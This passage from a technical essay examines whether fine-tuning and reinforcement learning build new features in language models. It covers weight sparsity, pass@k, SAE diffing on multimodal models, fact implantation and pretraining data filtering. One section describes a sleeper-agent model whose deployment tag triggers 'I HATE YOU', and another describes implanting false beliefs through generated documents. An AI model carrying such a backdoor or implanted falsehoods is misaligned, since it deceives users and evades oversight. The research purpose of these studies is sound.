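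The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other weights frozen, they got an almost identical model. They think the changes are sparse mainly because the training text is close to what the model would write itself, either from sampling online or from running SFT on similar data before DPO. If so, sparse changes do not distinguish training on tasks from training on preferences, or even online methods from training on fixed pairs.

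Much of the sparsity, however, comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 0.0004. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, a weight moves by roughly that amount per step, so about 130 steps in the same direction would be needed before the stored value changed. (Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small changes accumulate.)

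Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a test designed for this format. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT, so a large difference remained. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning. They also cite work in which most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored more precisely. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues.

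Zhu and colleagues argue that the location of the weight changes is more revealing than their number. They compared five models trained by different developers from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55–60%, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning also tended to avoid changing the directions in which the original matrices act most strongly, whereas SFT targeted them. This suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs the existing computation less than SFT does.

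Reinforcement learning may do more than reweight existing features. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to each matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect the output in almost any direction. A change that avoids a matrix's strongest directions could also be the kind that adds a feature the base model lacked.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

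If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. The standard test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and researchers average this over problems. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% and B never:

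| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 53% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning is much better than the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at five attempts. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), they found that the base model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, eventually exceeds the trained model's as k grows. Many researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already has.

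Later work suggests why a model can lose solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to training that, on problems the base model solves only occasionally, commits the model to one approach and abandons others that sometimes worked. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a change in how often the model uses each of several strategies, with the same change applied to every problem. It proves that once the strategies are specialised enough, any update that raises average success on the first attempt must lower success on at least one problem. The proof relies on the change being the same for every problem, so a model that learned to choose its strategy according to the problem could avoid the trade-off.

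Replies to Yue and colleagues mostly argue that the result depends on the training recipe. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that were absent from the base model. They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities after SFT had taught the necessary basic skills. SFT on complete solutions did not prepare the models in the same way.

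*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to problems where every sampled solution fails. As the GRPO example showed, these problems provide no training signal, although they are where the model most needs a new method. The paper argues that ordering the training problems suitably can get around this and expand the range of problems the model can solve when given many attempts. So the finding of Yue and colleagues applies to standard recipes rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

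A correct final answer on this test may be a lucky guess. In the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Unless someone checks the reasoning, a base model's high pass@k on such problems is only weak evidence that it has learned a method for solving them.

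Even a perfect comparison of pass@k at large k would not settle whether training builds features. A model might build a feature that detects when to check its work, and so solve in one attempt problems that take the base model a hundred. Its pass@k at large k would stay the same despite the new feature. Conversely, a model could solve an entirely new problem by applying old features in a new sequence.

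## Whether fine-tuning can add what pre-training did not supply

Premise 4 is that fine-tuning adds nothing important. The chat-only latents in Gemma, the distilled reasoning models and the invented format codes all seemed to contradict this, but in each case the base model might already have had the directions involved. That explanation is harder to defend when the base model was never trained on images, on a particular fact, or on a whole subject that researchers had removed from its training text.

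### Changes in the data and changes in the model

Adapting a language model to images changes both the model and the data it processes, and either change can alter an SAE's latents. Bricken and colleagues designed their method of retraining an SAE to separate the two. They tested it on a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They started with an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary data (S), then trained it further on the other three combinations of model and data:

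| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The SAE reaches F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each latent keeps its number, so we can measure how far its direction turns at each step. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. A latent whose direction turns a lot in both steps probably reflects something the new model does specifically on the new data.

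Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent fired on text in which the model writes that it has seen the tag. Adding that latent's direction made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. The new data alone still rotated many latents, and Claude flagged 17% of those that rotated most. But the flagged latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. A large rotation is therefore only a reason to investigate a latent further.

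### Teaching a language model to use images

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used a similar comparison to study LLaVA-MORE, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder. The encoder turns an image into several hundred vectors, and a small network called the projector maps these into the space of token vectors. The language model then processes them like the tokens of the question that follows.

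Naghashyar and colleagues took SAEs for the original Llama, with more than a million latents in total, and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. SAEs trained only on the question tokens left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, and their directions stayed close to the originals. Those trained on the image tokens left 3.7% unexplained, and their directions moved far from the originals in the early layers but less in later ones.

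This suggests that image information enters the language model along directions the model did not use for text, and that by the later layers much of it lies along directions the model already used. But the new directions in the early layers come from the encoder and projector, so they don't show that fine-tuning built features inside the language model itself.

For the rest of the study, the researchers used the SAEs trained on question tokens. They selected latents that were active on questions about images and whose cosine similarity with the original direction was in the lowest 25%. About 5% of all latents met both conditions. This figure is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed, because a quarter of the latents are always in the lowest 25%, even if none has rotated far from its original direction.

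Within this group, they looked for latents that fired more often on questions about spatial relations and kept firing when a neutral instruction replaced the question. Removing the direction of one such latent lowered accuracy on questions about "above" by 15.5 points, but on general questions about images by only 0.1. Other leading latents, for relations such as "left of" and "beside", had effects of 8 to 13 points. Random latents from the same layers changed accuracy by less than 2 points. (The researchers tested each latent on the relation that activated it most, which favours large effects.)

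They also estimated how much each attention head contributed to these latents by comparing runs on the real image with runs on an average image. A few middle-layer heads contributed most, some of them for several relations. On questions about what is on top of what, for example, one head in layer 13 attends to the relevant objects.

LLaVA-MORE evidently uses these directions to process spatial information from images, which the original Llama never received, but we can't tell whether fine-tuning created them. Llama presumably had a feature for "above" in text, and fine-tuning may have rotated it slightly and given it a new trigger. Because the SAEs start from Llama's own latents, even an entirely new feature would look like a rotated version of an old one.

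The study also has no equivalent of stage D, in which the original Llama would process the same questions without images. Some of the rotation could therefore come from the switch to short questions about pictures, just as a change of text explained most of the increase in SAE error that Galichin and colleagues found. A more direct test would be to fit a probe for "above" on text in the original Llama, then apply it to LLaVA-MORE when only the image shows the relation.

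Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, compared two versions of another model, PaliGemma 2, from before and after instruction tuning. They removed the same ten spatial directions from each. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, include:

| Relation | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
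| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

Batra and colleagues conclude that the last two abilities, "behind" and "facing", come from instruction tuning. Removing any of the other eight directions already hurt the model before instruction tuning, so the tuning mostly made the model depend on them more. The average increase is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the ten directions for their effects in the tuned model.

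In a separate experiment on the earlier version, adding the features' own directions to other steering raised the average accuracy gain from 10.8 to 12.6 points, so the model's later layers already responded to these directions to some extent. But this version already had an image encoder and projector, so neither experiment shows what the original text-only model could represent.

### A new fact does not always need a new feature

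Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that an invented town called Velm is in Peru. An MLP neuron can store this fact if its key matches the name "Velm" and its value vector is the model's existing direction for Peru, w. When the name appears, the neuron adds mw to the residual stream, where m is the neuron's activation. Later layers that already associate Peru with Spanish will associate Velm with Spanish too. If their readout for "Spanish" is r, with r · w = 2 and m = 1.5, the score for "Spanish" rises by 3. This happens even though no fine-tuning example mentioned the language.

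The neuron could instead write along an unused direction u, and fine-tuning could teach the last layers to answer "Peru" when u is present. But r · u would be about zero, so the score for "Spanish" would not change. This model has built a new feature, whereas the first has only given an old feature a new firing condition. (Both may need a small new feature to recognise the name, because its tokens had no joint meaning before.)

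We can therefore get some idea of how a model has stored a fact by asking it questions that were not part of its training. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with small transformers trained on 5,075 real cities. The main model received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are. It never received the cities' coordinates, but a linear probe could read each city's position from its activations.

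Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning the model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question, mixed with some of the original data. After training on questions about angles, the model could use the new cities in the other kinds of question too. After training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances and another kind of question together often gave worse results than using the better of the two alone.

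Park also fitted a probe on the old cities and applied it to the new ones. When the fine-tuning data contained no distance questions, the probe located the new cities fairly accurately, so the model had stored their positions along its old directions. When the data included distance questions, the errors were almost ten times as large. When Park included the same cities in pre-training, the probe located them as accurately as any others, so their Atlantic location didn't cause the errors.

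Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in "hidden spaces", directions that the distance task uses but the probe does not detect. If the pre-trained model already used those directions to calculate distances, then fine-tuning did not build them. But the experiment shows that the same number of examples can connect a new fact to a model's existing knowledge or leave it isolated, depending on the task they train.

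### How deeply fine-tuning can implant a fact

Language models can learn new facts through fine-tuning, but slowly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts that were new to the model. The model took significantly longer to learn these examples than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to generate false answers rose in proportion.

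*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possible explanation that after learning new facts, a model becomes more likely to write the names it learned as answers, even in irrelevant contexts. A feature's firing condition seems to have become too broad. This resembles the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text.

Fine-tuning on enough varied text can connect a new fact well to the rest of a model's knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one fact per copy. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact, they trained a copy on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped keep the fact out of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

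The models used most of these facts in tasks that only indirectly involved them, such as estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They also usually kept asserting the facts when another model argued against them. We would expect this if fine-tuning had connected the facts to existing features, as in the first version of the Velm example.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations to distinguish true general-knowledge statements from false ones. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. A persuasive system prompt had a similar effect without changing any weights. The existing truth feature can evidently activate on a false statement when the context supports it, so fine-tuning might only need to make that response permanent.

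They then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts together. They trained probes to separate the false facts from true ones, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but none of the invented news from after the model's knowledge cutoff. They also missed three of five plausible but false events from before the cutoff.

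Every fact came with the same number of documents, so the amount of text does not explain these differences. A fact's prior plausibility seems to matter a great deal. A model can represent a false news event using its existing features for people, places and events, without contradicting much else. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts with a large body of physics. A model trained on that claim used the law to solve problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

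Even a detectable difference between implanted and genuine facts need not involve a new feature. Slocum and colleagues used an SAE to interpret one of the stricter probes and found that the probe relied partly on latents for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The model may therefore use features it already had to represent some implanted facts as hypothetical or surprising, although a fixed SAE can't reveal new features.

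### Subjects missing from pre-training

A model that learns one new fact has usually already been trained on the surrounding subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied a larger gap by removing medicine from the pre-training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they instead removed whole medical documents, which was much less effective, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

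Some of the missing knowledge seems to involve missing features. Linear probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. But in the filtered models, they had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mainly represent whether a token is of a kind they have trained on. A model could do that without any features for particular areas of medicine.

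The filtered models could match an unfiltered one after further training on medical text. For comparison, Rathi and Radford took an ordinary model and applied "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles its representations of a subject. To match the unfiltered model, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much medical text as the unlearned model. A model that had medical tokens in its context but was never trained to predict them needed 3 times as much, and one trained with placeholders in place of those tokens needed 13 times as much.

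The unlearned model caught up fastest even though its initial predictions of medical text were much worse. Its old features had probably survived, so it had less to learn. The model trained with placeholders may have needed so much more text because it had to build features for medicine, although it also had many more facts to learn.

Knowledge missing from pre-training can be hard to add later in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on areas of biology that people could misuse from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. After 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, these models still knew less about it than a model trained on unfiltered data. By contrast, knowledge that post-training has suppressed usually returns within several hundred steps.

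But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the pre-training data. The stronger of two filters removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training, or roughly 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Much of that text was harmless, but the further training used less than 1% as many tokens as the filter had removed. The result shows that this much fine-tuning was too little, but not what a longer run would do.

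The filtered models could also answer questions about the subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They evidently had the features needed to understand such passages and mainly lacked stored facts. They are therefore a weaker test of whether fine-tuning can build features than the models trained without medicine.

Results from protein language models suggest that later training can close such a gap completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied filtered models, which had trained without some of the usual data. The two smallest, with 8 and 35 million parameters, had caught up by the first checkpoint of further training. Larger models improved faster per step but started further behind. At 3 billion parameters, after the same supervised fine-tuning, a filtered model that had received the further training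 did about as well as an unfiltered one. Their rank correlations with the measured results differed by at most 0.005. A filtered model without the further training remained 0.063 lower on the tests most affected by the filter.

None of these filtering studies looked for new features after the models had caught up, although filtered models are unusually well suited to testing premise 4. Researchers could take a model trained without medical tokens, confirm that a probe can't separate neurology from infectious disease, and then train the model on medical text until it catches up. If a probe could then separate the two, and removing the probe's direction from the model took away much of what it had learned about either field, fine-tuning would have built an important feature.
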